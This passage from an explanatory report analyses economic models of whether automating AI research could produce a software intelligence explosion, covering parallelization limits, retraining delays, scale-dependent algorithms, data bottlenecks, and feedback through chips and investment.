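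These arguments apply less directly to AI software than to most research. Benjamin Jones accepts that AI could multiply progress enormously in fields such as software design, where thinking makes up nearly all the work. He expects much smaller gains in drug development and particle physics, which depend heavily on experiments. AI research has features of both, since it produces software but needs large experiments to do so.

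The historical examples also involve machines that became vastly better at a limited set of tasks, so they gained efficiency but not capability. In Tadepalli's model, efficiency gains alone can't sustain an acceleration either. The reply to the two Joneses is that AI may keep taking over new tasks, and the human share may shrink quickly enough that the remaining tasks don't hold back the rest. If σ is 0.61, the capability condition requires the human share to fall by more than 24% each time cumulative research doubles. Tadepalli's baseline figures imply a fall of about 60%.

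That pace may not last, because new tools can create new work for people. Computers took over important calculations in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important research tasks, according to comments by the economist Bronwyn Hall that Benjamin Jones cites. If the human share of AI research stopped shrinking, the limit on research effort would depend on where it stopped. With σ at 0.5, research effort could rise at most fourfold if people kept half of the tasks, and 10,000-fold if they kept 1%.

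## Limits on doing research in parallel and on the speed of experiments

Even if AI did every research task and had plenty of compute for experiments, adding researchers might stop helping. Some work has to wait for earlier results, and a large team can easily do the same work twice.

### Why two identical teams don't produce twice the ideas

Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling all the inputs to research might not double its output. A factory with twice the inputs can make at least twice as many goods by repeating what it already does, but two identical research teams might write the same paper about the same algorithm, and the second copy would be worth almost nothing.

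Suppose a field contains 100 improvements and one team finds 30 of them. A second team that thinks exactly like the first finds the same 30. If the second team instead finds 30 independently, about nine of them overlap with the first team's, and together the teams find about 51. If the teams divide the field so that their finds don't overlap, they find 60. In these three cases λ, the parallelization parameter, is 0, about 0.77 and 1.

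The Jones equation allows for duplication through λ, but it treats λ as a constant. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researchers therefore speeds up progress by the same percentage as going from 1 billion to 2 billion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a λ of 0.75 for technology as a whole, and notes that λ is hard to separate from β in the data. With this value, software that doubles once a year would double every 17 minutes if there were a million times as many researchers.

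*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also suggests that λ might fall as the AI workforce grows quickly, because the workforce could start with the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel, leaving harder ones for AI researchers added later. If λ were 0.75 for the first thousandfold increase in researchers and 0.25 for the next, the combined millionfold increase would make progress 1,000 times faster, compared with about 32,000 times if λ stayed at 0.75.

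### A ceiling on useful research effort

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that at any moment research effort is useful only up to a limit. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, building and testing improvements. Better tools raise the limit. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once.

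Trammell calls such tools and methods "parallelization technology". In his model, effective research effort equals either the raw inputs or the amount that this technology can use, whichever is smaller. With the stock of chips fixed and AI doing all the research, this means

R = min(cS, P)

where cS is the AI workforce and P is the most effort that current methods can divide, coordinate and recombine. Once the workforce is larger than P, extra researchers add nothing until P rises.

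The outcome then depends on how quickly better software raises P. Suppose each doubling of S multiplies P by 2^p. When P is the limit, software's growth rate is proportional to S^(pλ−β), so growth accelerates only if r exceeds 1/p. The table uses a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.3, so r is 2. It starts just after automation has shortened software's doubling time from a year to six months and the workforce has reached the ceiling.

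| p | Result | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for a 1,000-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No binding limit | 0.81 | 2.1 years |
| 0.75 | Slower explosion | 0.90 | 3.1 years |
| 0.5 | Higher but steady growth | 1 | 5.0 years |
| 0.25 | Fading growth | 1.11 | 8.7 years |

Trammell's three cases correspond to the first three rows. In the third, software keeps doubling every six months, but the pace never increases further. Without automation, a 1,000-fold improvement would take ten years, so even the fading case saves more than a year.

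An r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion on fixed chips, but no longer sufficient. The lower r is, the less P can lag behind. At an r of 2, acceleration continues if p is above 0.5, but at an r of 1.2, p has to exceed 0.83.

Trammell thinks historical data provide little evidence about p because parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough for a shortage of researchers to be the tighter limit. Research workforces have also grown slowly. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow 100-fold, while a fully automated workforce could grow that much within months or years at the current pace of efficiency gains.

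### Experiments in sequence

One source of the ceiling is what Trammell calls serial depth. Training runs and experiments include computations that can't start until earlier ones finish. If a project needs ten three-day rounds of experiments, each depending on the results of the one before, it takes at least 30 days. More chips allow more projects to run side by side, but shortening each project requires a technological advance, such as faster chips.

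Researchers can't avoid the wait by running every possible experiment at once, because there are far too many possibilities. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure far too big for light to have crossed since the Big Bang.

This limit is separate from the quantity of experimental compute. A company could have idle chips and still be waiting for a result.

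### Coordinating a million researchers

The other source of the ceiling is coordination. A million AI researchers must follow different plans, learn from one another's results and fit their work together. Trammell cites Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, as an example of technology that raises the ceiling.

AI systems that do research have some advantages over human researchers here. New copies can start with the same weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and the same context, so they don't need years of education or weeks of introduction to a project. They can also share code and experiment logs directly, and they presumably won't leave to start a competing company.

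Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to reduce this problem eventually, because neural networks are much easier to alter than human brains, and AI teams could be made more diverse than human ones.

Switching from human to AI researchers could therefore raise P a great deal at once. If P rose a thousandfold, that would be enough for ten doublings of the workforce, even if P rose no further. But automation might expand the workforce that much immediately, since Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million AI researchers at one company is already thousands of times the number of people that leading companies employ.

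### Retraining each generation

Training a new leading model takes about three months and is probably the longest single wait in AI research. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

As in his model with Houlden, developers use one extra doubling of software to halve training time, so it takes six doublings instead of five to double the pace of progress, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters more when the loop is very strong. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace without retraining, developers would need two with it.

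This calculation is pessimistic because it treats research and training as separate steps, when researchers can keep improving software while a model trains. But it also assumes that a run using half the compute can finish in half the time. Davidson warns that retraining could slow progress much more if developers can't spread training over enough chips to shorten runs this much.

He also built spreadsheet models of a sudden start, in which AI takes over research when software is already improving about ten times faster than in early 2025. In the version with retraining, half the compute goes to research and half to continuous training. The table gives the number of months until capabilities become infinite in the model.

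| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Initial doubling time (months) | No retraining | Retraining, first run took 30 days | Retraining, first run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

A 100-day first run roughly triples the time because new training takes a while to become significant relative to the training already done. In Davidson's example, a unit of training compute is worth four times as much after 60 days as at the start, but the accumulated total has grown by only 60%. He concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already become much shorter or AI improves a lot without full retraining.

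The 20% figure applies if automation is gradual and training runs shorten along the way, while the spreadsheets apply if automation is sudden. Automation has been fairly gradual so far, but training runs haven't become noticeably shorter. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still put them at three months or more.

### Feedback with a fixed delay

Neither of Davidson's calculations sets a minimum delay between finding an improvement and using it in research. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, add one to the Jones equation. The workforce at time t depends on the software of a time D earlier, while the difficulty of new ideas depends on the latest software:

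dS/dt = k S(t)^(1−β) [cS(t−D)]^λ

As in Ord's stepwise model, S then never reaches infinity for any value of r, because earlier software has already determined the size of the workforce for each period of length D.

Growth can still be enormous. If r is above 1, the logarithm of S eventually grows by a factor of r in every period of length D. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Once growth has settled into this pattern, software that has improved a millionfold reaches a trillionfold improvement in that time. At an r of 1.2, this takes about 11.4 months.

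The proof doesn't cover systems in which some improvements take effect immediately. Developers can already improve one model repeatedly through post-training, without the long wait for a new one. Chan and colleagues say that it is unclear how far this can go and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes limit progress.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a model with a delay to study the effects of a small extra improvement. The model has a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic, which equals the strength of the feedback times the fraction of the gain that survives the development process, divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. If this number is above 1, each gain leads to larger gains in later development cycles.

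In the Jones equation, λ is the strength of the feedback, β is the rate at which research gets harder, and r is λ/β. Some AI-generated work fails evaluation or never makes it into the next model, so the reproduction number is r multiplied by the fraction of the potential gain that remains. If half of the gain is lost this way, an r of 1.5 gives a reproduction number of only 0.75.

The delay doesn't change the threshold of 1, but it limits how quickly gains build on one another. Suppose software triples every year, r is 1.2, β is 0.5 and no gains are lost. A breakthrough puts software slightly ahead of where it would have been. That lead, measured on a logarithmic scale, would at first double in 6.3 years without a delay and in 8.3 years with the six-month delay that Burtsev assumes. Making all research ten times faster would reduce these times to 7.6 months and 2.6 years, respectively. However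 fast research became, the lead would take at least 1.9 years to double unless the delay got shorter.

That limit comes from a maximum growth rate of ln(reproduction number) divided by the delay. When no gains are lost, this rate equals the long-run rate at which the logarithm of S grows in the model by Li and colleagues. In both models, shortening the delay eventually matters more than adding researchers.

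A delay doesn't prevent very fast progress once strong feedback has built up. In the most extreme of Burtsev's scenarios, AI moves from 50% to 80% of the way to the limit of current methods in 0.45 years, which is less than a single delay, compared with 72 years without feedback. Burtsev chose the parameter values to illustrate the model, and nobody has measured the strength of the feedback.

His model also covers exchange between organisations. A group of AI developers can have a reproduction number above 1 even if each developer's own number is below 1, because one developer's improvements help the others. In his illustration, an open group with a delay of 0.5 years goes from 50% to 80% in 2.8 years. Closed laboratories take 6.1 years, even though they have a shorter delay of 0.3 years and put in more effort.

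### Measuring the limits

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and measuring how much progress they make in a fixed time. At some size, additional agents would mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much larger a group can get before this happens.

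The experiment has to separate the progress lost by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem. One way is to keep the total effort the same and vary the size of the team. Ten agents working for ten days and 100 agents working for one day both provide 100 agent-days. If the work divides perfectly, both teams should make the same progress. If λ is 0.5, the larger team should make only about a third as much, at least while the gains are small. Ten thousand agents would have about 14 minutes, enough for only ten training runs of 86 seconds in a row. If they made less progress than the smaller teams, the cause could be too little time for steps that must happen in order, as well as poor coordination. Giving the agents faster chips would help to distinguish the two.

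The history of the contest could provide another test. Different teams could have found the past improvements at the same time if these also work without one another, but the improvements probably had to come in sequence if most of them help only in combination with those found before them.

The delay is easier to measure, at least for the companies, which know how long a training run takes and when a new model starts helping their researchers. They could also track how many AI-generated improvements reach the next model, which would give an estimate of the surviving fraction in Burtsev's model. The strength of the feedback is harder to estimate, because that requires comparing research done with better and worse AI while compute and staff stay the same.

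## Algorithms that need larger training runs, and the need for data

A fixed stock of chips limits the size of the largest training run as well as the number of experiments. Most modellers leave out the limit on training runs because they assume that capability depends on effective compute, S × T, where S is software quality and T is training compute. Under this assumption, making software ten times better has the same effect as using ten times as much compute, whatever the size of the training run.

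Researchers can't observe S directly, so they usually calculate it as the part of the improvement in AI that growing compute doesn't explain, much as economists calculate productivity growth. They measured it over years when training compute was growing about fourfold a year. If S and T multiply, forecasters can still apply the historical r to a world with fixed compute, because the same research would have raised S just as much with T held constant. But if some improvements appear only in larger training runs, part of the measured growth in S depended on growth in T and would stop when T stopped growing.

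### Which innovations depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption by training small language models. They began with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. They varied the activation function, the encoding of word order, the normalisation of signals inside the network, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser. The largest efficiency gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the normalisation step, while the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

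The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates suggests that a modern Transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as an early one, but the measured difference was a factor of 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in a Model T, which would exaggerate the contribution of better engines.

They then trained three designs at a range of sizes: the modern Transformer, a Transformer with four components returned to an early form, and an LSTM, the main type of language model before the Transformer. In each design, the reducible part of the model's error fell as a power of compute. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the early one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers benefit almost equally from extra compute, but the LSTM benefits less, so the gap widens as training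 runs grow. If the modern Transformer's compute grows tenfold, the LSTM's must grow about 24-fold to match the improvement, which increases the Transformer's compute advantage 2.4-fold. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a low level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

A change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data also matters more at large scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Two years later, the Chinchilla study found that model size and training data should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this correction from published formulas instead of testing it.

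Extending their results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their estimate of a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers accounts for 352-fold, the better balance of model and data for 3.7-fold, and everything else for 2.6-fold. The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. With only 10^16 operations, the total gain is about 20-fold. That is 1.3-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold at the larger scale. (A separate small-scale total of about 76-fold also counts published estimates for better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens.)

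The large-scale figure relies on extending the fitted lines to training runs more than 10,000 times larger than any in the experiments. Changing the gap between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% moves the total to 485-fold or 35,860-fold, but the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the total in both cases. The LSTM might also have performed better with more tuning, since few researchers have studied how to scale it.

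Other evidence suggests scale could matter even more. The 2.6-fold remainder includes a fixed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), James Tillman cites two studies that estimate this gain at 7-fold and 20-fold in large runs and find that it grows with compute. He also expects reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks to depend on scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before a developer can reward it, but nobody has measured that dependence cleanly.

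### What this does to the software loop

When an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, growing compute can make a single invention look like continuing algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at the past pace of compute growth, the efficiency of mixture-of-experts Transformers relative to LSTMs rises about 63% a year even if nobody improves either design. Relative to ordinary Transformers, the same models stay twice as efficient, so measured progress is zero. A forecaster who uses an old algorithm as the baseline could therefore measure rapid progress that would end as soon as compute stopped growing.

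Using figures from an earlier version of the same study, Tillman calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. Even that slower progress came almost entirely from the one-time switch to Transformers.

If software progress is half as fast with fixed training compute, r is half as large. Tom Davidson accepts in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that this could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion. The estimate of r based on OpenAI's staff would fall from 1.29 to about 0.65. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate would change less, because they had already cut r from 3 to 1.7 to allow for hardware that no longer grows. Halving the 3 to 1.5 instead lowers their final figure from 1.2 to about 1.05.

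Fixed compute also makes it harder to discover algorithms whose benefits depend on scale. Henry Josephson, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was rarely a problem, and its value became clear only as models grew. Some algorithms may make small models worse. Automated researchers with little compute for experiments could therefore reject the ideas that would help most in a full training run.

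Tillman points out that scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. If each increase in compute makes new algorithms worthwhile, a loop that begins after several more years of compute growth might find many that are useless at today's scale. Estimates based on past progress could then be too high or too low. Epoch AI's Anson Ho doubts that large improvements at fixed compute are easy to find, since researchers would probably have found them already, but he doesn't rule out that far more capable AI researchers could find them.

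### When software stops helping

The appendix to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues gives an extreme example, in which

capability = min(S, T) × T

Here S helps only until it equals T. The table compares this with plain multiplication, using arbitrary units.

| Software S | Training compute T | S × T | min(S, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
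| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2,000,000 | 40,000 |

With T fixed at 100, the first tenfold improvement in software raises capability tenfold under both formulas. The next hundredfold improvement adds nothing under the min formula, because capability has reached its ceiling of T². Doubling compute then raises capability fourfold, because the larger run can also use some of the software improvements that had no effect at T = 100.

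Suppose AI research effort is proportional to capability. While S is below T, the loop works as usual. Once S passes T, capability stops improving, so research effort stops rising, and S grows more and more slowly if ideas get harder to find. If S starts at a tenth of T and its first three doublings take 12, 8.5 and 6 months, capability stops improving after 28 months. With a higher r, capability would reach the same ceiling sooner.

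Historical data might not reveal such a ceiling. If S had always been above T, capability would have equalled T², and dividing it by T would give a measured software level of T. Software would appear to improve as fast as compute grew, even if researchers had discovered nothing useful.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason why the problem may be smaller than past progress suggests. Developers expected ever larger training runs, so they had more reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale. An AI system told to improve itself on fixed compute might instead search for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as some academic laboratories do now. Economists call such a shift directed technical change. A rapid loop could still be possible, but it would depend on research that the leading companies have had little reason to do.

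### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, still multiply training compute by S to get effective compute, but assume that experimental compute is the only input to software research. In steady growth, S then grows r times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, effective compute grows 1 + r times as fast as either. The time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, rises as a power of effective compute, so its growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

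If compute growth halves, a horizon that doubled every 7 months doubles every 14 months instead. When the model also includes human researchers, halving compute growth alone still slows the horizon's growth by about 45%, rather than 50%.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each developer used nearly the same algorithms for all the models in its family. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizons within the families, or 95% after adjusting for how developers had divided compute between model size and data. The relationship flattened somewhat among the largest models.

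They then applied OpenAI's own 2025 projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed further because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Allowing for the flattening lengthens the delays, from two years to seven for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability.

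Horizons have grown faster since 2023 than over the longer period this forecast is based on, so newer data would probably bring all the dates forward. The forecast also isn't evidence against a software explosion, because it rests on the assumption that AI researchers add nothing without more compute, which rules one out. It describes how much progress would slow if that assumption were true.

### How much progress comes from data

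Training data counts as software in these models, and it may account for most of the progress that forecasters call algorithmic. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) compares Llama 2 (2023) with Qwen3 (2025). Their architecture and training setup are practically identical, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 learned from a larger collection with a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge argues from experience and offers no detailed measurements. He suggests training old and new model designs on both old and new data to see whether design or data matters more.

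Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small version of this experiment. They chose a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold, so data contributed about twice as much on a logarithmic scale.

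Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipe as mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each explains 88% of the variation in scores. But their joint estimate of 1.57-fold a year comes to about 15-fold over six years, far less than the 44-fold from multiplying the separate gains. Separate estimates therefore overstate the combined improvement, as they did for the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

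The balance may differ in leading models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit more from careful filtering than large models, which can learn from lower-quality text. Many improvements to model design also matter because they keep very large training runs stable, which small experiments can't show. Most of the newer datasets are better selections from the same web crawl, so progress from better selection has a limit.

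Data could weaken or strengthen the loop. If progress depends on human experts writing examples, more AI researchers may not speed it up much. If AI can produce equally good data, progress may need neither human experts nor larger training runs. Ho suggests that an explosion might come from better reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise. He also notes that AI improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by algorithms that need larger training runs.

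### Whether data would stop the loop

AI research itself takes skills that are hard to find in existing data. Tom Reed, a former policy researcher, lists some of them in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a 2026 article in the AI news publication Transformer, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. Reed expects that collecting this knowledge and learning to use it will stretch a takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds reinforcement learning environments for leading developers, says a shortage of human experts already limits his work.

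Davidson agrees that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, but his Forethought essay argues that it wouldn't stop the loop once that research is automated. More efficient software needs less data as well as less compute to reach the same capability, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments, so the loop doesn't need an ever larger supply.

He does expect two slowdowns. First, developers now improve data by drawing on human experts and human-built software. Once AI surpasses the best human work, it will have to create better examples itself, for instance by thinking for a long time about each one. Second, AI will invent methods that no human has written about. Today's models work well with the Transformer partly because their training data includes an enormous number of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. The next model would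 learn much less from a few papers by AI researchers on a new method, so AI might fall below human level on its own inventions until developers found better ways to teach it.

Davidson thinks these problems would slow every stage by a similar proportion, or slow progress only once. If every doubling takes 50% longer, doublings of 12, 8.5 and 6 months become 18, 12.7 and 9 months. Each doubling is still shorter than the one before, and the time until the equation reaches infinity rises from 41 months to about 61. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

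In the Jones equation, a constant handicap lowers k and leaves r unchanged, but a handicap that grows with S raises β instead, and even slow growth could be enough to end the acceleration. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2. If the data problem slows research by a further 8% with each doubling of software, β rises to 0.62 and r falls to 0.97. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on good data not becoming steadily harder to make as AI improves. He points out that data in many fields is already close to the best human level, apparently without a slowdown, but this is little evidence of how hard it would be to make data far above that level.

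### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop requires AI that is good at AI research, but this AI may not be good at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Their condition for software progress to accelerate includes only narrow capabilities. These could include mathematics and much of programming, where AI can check its answers easily.

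Broad capabilities accelerate only if better software keeps improving them enough. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, software's growth rate rises by about 7% with each doubling of S. If the effect of 1% more S on broad capabilities shrinks by 10% with each doubling, perhaps because data on other kinds of work is scarce, the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by about 3.5% with each doubling, even as software accelerates. AI might quickly solve long-standing problems in mathematics while progress in messier fields stayed slow.

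A narrow acceleration could become a broad one if AI researchers discovered a way to learn new skills from far less data, which Davidson expects to happen. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method mastered both games, and the Transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. He adds that humans evolved their learning method as hunters and later used it to learn abstract mathematics.

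*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* replies that efficient learning can't make up for data that doesn't exist, and that AI researchers can't write good simulations of tasks they don't yet understand. Companies may also refuse to share their private data because it gives them an advantage over competitors. Davidson thinks that AI developers could pay companies enough to share it, or train a separate system for each company. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion.

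He calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work, AI would have about 300 years of experience in that job within four months. The recordings would cover many ordinary working days, but none would show how a two-year project turned out.

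## Feedback through better chips, more chips and investment

The software loop alone is limited to the chips that already exist. In practice, the supply of chips grows every year, and AI could speed up that growth by designing better chips, building more of them, or raising the income that pays for them.

These loops act more slowly than feedback through better software, since a new chip design takes many months to come into wide use and a new factory takes years. Investment acts quickly for a single company, which can rent more chips as soon as it has the money, but AI developers as a group can't get more chips than the factories make.

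The gains from the loops multiply because the amount of AI labour developers can run equals their spending on chips, times the computing power per dollar, times the software level. If each doubles, AI labour rises eightfold.

### Better chips

Data on chips go back much further than data on AI software, and the returns to research look better. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of about 40 semiconductor firms and equipment makers, then divided it by the wage of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. From 1971 to 2014, that number rose 18-fold, or 6.8% a year, while chip density doubled about every two years, or 35% a year with continuous compounding. Because density grew at a fairly steady rate, dividing one growth rate by the other is safer here than it was for chess engines, and it gives an r of 35/6.8, or about 5.

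Chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times. So despite an 18-fold fall in research productivity, chip research still has far higher returns than any of the software fields except perhaps SAT solvers.

The result depends on whose spending counts as chip research. The table shows the same 35% divided by four of the growth rates that Bloom and colleagues give for research effort.

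| Measure of research effort | Rise, 1971–2014 | r |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: spending weighted by each firm's share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 7.3 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 5.1 |
| Broad, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 4.6 |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 2.6 |

The Intel figure is the least useful. Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its growth is a poor guide to the field's. Even so, every version is well above 1.

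In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson and colleagues start from a similar figure of 5 for computing power per dollar and adjust it for a world where AI does the thinking. If human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research, and the rest is equipment that AI doesn't supply, r falls to 3. Better chips also let developers train more capable models, which roughly doubles r to 6. They then lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements are made first, and by a further unspecified amount because some experts think current chip technology is close to its physical limits. They conclude that r is still comfortably above 1.

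The doubling from 3 to 6 is the least secure step because it relies on the same speculative conversion between better copies and more copies as the software estimate. Without the doubling, the adjustment for easy improvements would leave r at 2.

There are other reasons to doubt that the returns of 1971 to 2014 will carry over to future chips. Bloom and colleagues point out that an idea from another field, such as materials science, appears in their data as higher productivity in chip research. An AI workforce would lose this help if it worked only on chips. Transistor density is also only a proxy for useful computation per dollar, which is what AI developers want to increase.

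### More chips, and the money to buy them

Building chips takes physical work, so AI can automate the whole process only with robots that can build and run factories. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories in the same time, which by itself gives an r of 1. If the robots, or the AI systems running on the extra chips, also improve robot technology, r is higher. Scarce raw materials tend to lower r, though Davidson and colleagues note that innovation has so far more than offset scarcity.

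The investment loop can run through ordinary markets, without a company deciding to build robots that build robots. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate how fast an economy would grow if AI could do every worker's job and technology otherwise stood still. Savings pay for AI workers and other capital, these produce more output, and people save part of that too. With parameters for the US economy, the yearly growth rate is roughly

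1,262 × s / c^0.7

where s is the share of output that people save and c is the cost in dollars of enough computing power to replace one worker. Erdil and Besiroglu took 2023 chip prices and an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, which put c at $15,000. A saving rate of 20% then gives growth of about 30% a year, their definition of explosive growth. This growth is exponential and never reaches infinity.

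Growth is very sensitive to c. If the brain performs 10^16 operations per second, c is $150,000 and growth is only 6% a year. Each tenfold fall in hardware costs makes growth five times faster. At the rate Erdil and Besiroglu cite, a halving every 2.5 years, such a fall takes about eight years. But the formula leaves out robots. If every AI worker also needed a $100,000 machine, about the price of an industrial welding robot in 2015, a c of $15,000 would become $115,000 and growth would fall from 30% to 7%. The formula also leaves out wear. Chips that lost 30% of their value each year would require a saving rate of about 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached.

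Investment takes time to turn into working factories and data centres. Erdil and Besiroglu model this by letting actual investment catch up gradually with the amount people set aside. If growth would be g without delays and the average delay is D years, growth becomes

(√(1 + 4gD) − 1) / 2D

They expect delays of a few years and give an example in which growth falls to about 62% of what it would have been. They consider this loss small compared with the other uncertainties, which is reasonable for an economy growing at 30% a year. But their formula gives much larger losses at the growth rates that models of an intelligence explosion predict.

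| Yearly growth rate without delays | With an average delay of three years |
|---|---|
| 30% | 19% |
| 100% | 43% |
| 1,000% | 167% |

Slow construction therefore does little to stop economic growth from speeding up, but it keeps the physical feedback loops much slower than the software loop could be.

### Forethought's odds for each loop

Davidson and colleagues at Forethought judged how likely each loop would be to keep accelerating after AI had taken over the relevant work.

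| Loops at work | Probability of accelerating progress |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 50% |
| Chip design alone | 65% |
| Chip production alone | 80% |
| Software and chip design | 75% |
| All three | 90% |

They call these figures very rough and leave out anything people might do to slow the process, such as regulation. By their estimates, the slower loops are more likely to accelerate, and the most likely one takes years per round.

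Forethought combines loops by adding their r values and checking whether the total exceeds 1. Two loops with an r of 0.6 would each fade alone but accelerate together. This makes the combined probabilities look oddly low. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one of software and chip design could accelerate alone would be 82.5%, before counting cases where neither r exceeds 1 but their sum does. The stated 75% for the two combined makes sense only if the loops tend to succeed or fail together, and the note gives reasons why they might. Both chip loops are weaker if more computing power doesn't make AI more intelligent, and all the loops are weaker if more intelligence doesn't help research much.

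### A network of research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in one model of the economy. It treats research as an innovation network, in which progress in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive.

Two sectors are enough to show why this matters. Let S be the software level and H the computing power that a dollar buys, and suppose that their growth rates are proportional to

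H^a / S^β for software, and S^b / H^δ for hardware

In both sectors ideas get harder to find, at rates β and δ, so each would slow down if the other stopped improving. The spillover exponents a and b measure how strongly better chips speed up software research and how strongly better software speeds up chip research. If β and δ are both 0.5 and a and b are both 0.6, doubling S and H together divides each growth rate by 2^0.5 and multiplies it by 2^0.6, so both sectors grow 7% faster than before.

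The spillovers need not be equal, because a strong enough spillover in one direction can make up for a weak one in the other. Software's growth rate rises when hardware grows more than β/a times as fast as software, and hardware's growth rate rises when hardware grows less than b/δ times as fast as software. Both conditions can hold together only if ab is greater than βδ. With a at 0.2 and b at 1.5, for example, the product of the spillovers is 0.30 and the product of the difficulty parameters is 0.25, so both sectors accelerate as long as hardware improves between 2.5 and 3 times as fast as software.

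The full model has software research, hardware research, research on all other technology, and the production of goods and services. Growth becomes explosive if

fY + fS rS + fH rH + fA rA/(1−α) > 1

Each f is the share of a sector's human tasks that AI has taken over, and each r is the return to research in that sector. α is capital owners' share of income, a different quantity from Davidson and Houlden's α. To see where the terms come from, suppose AI labour rises by 1% and the number of people stays the same.

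- Software, fS rS: research effort rises by fS percent, because AI does that share of the work, and software eventually improves by rS times as much.
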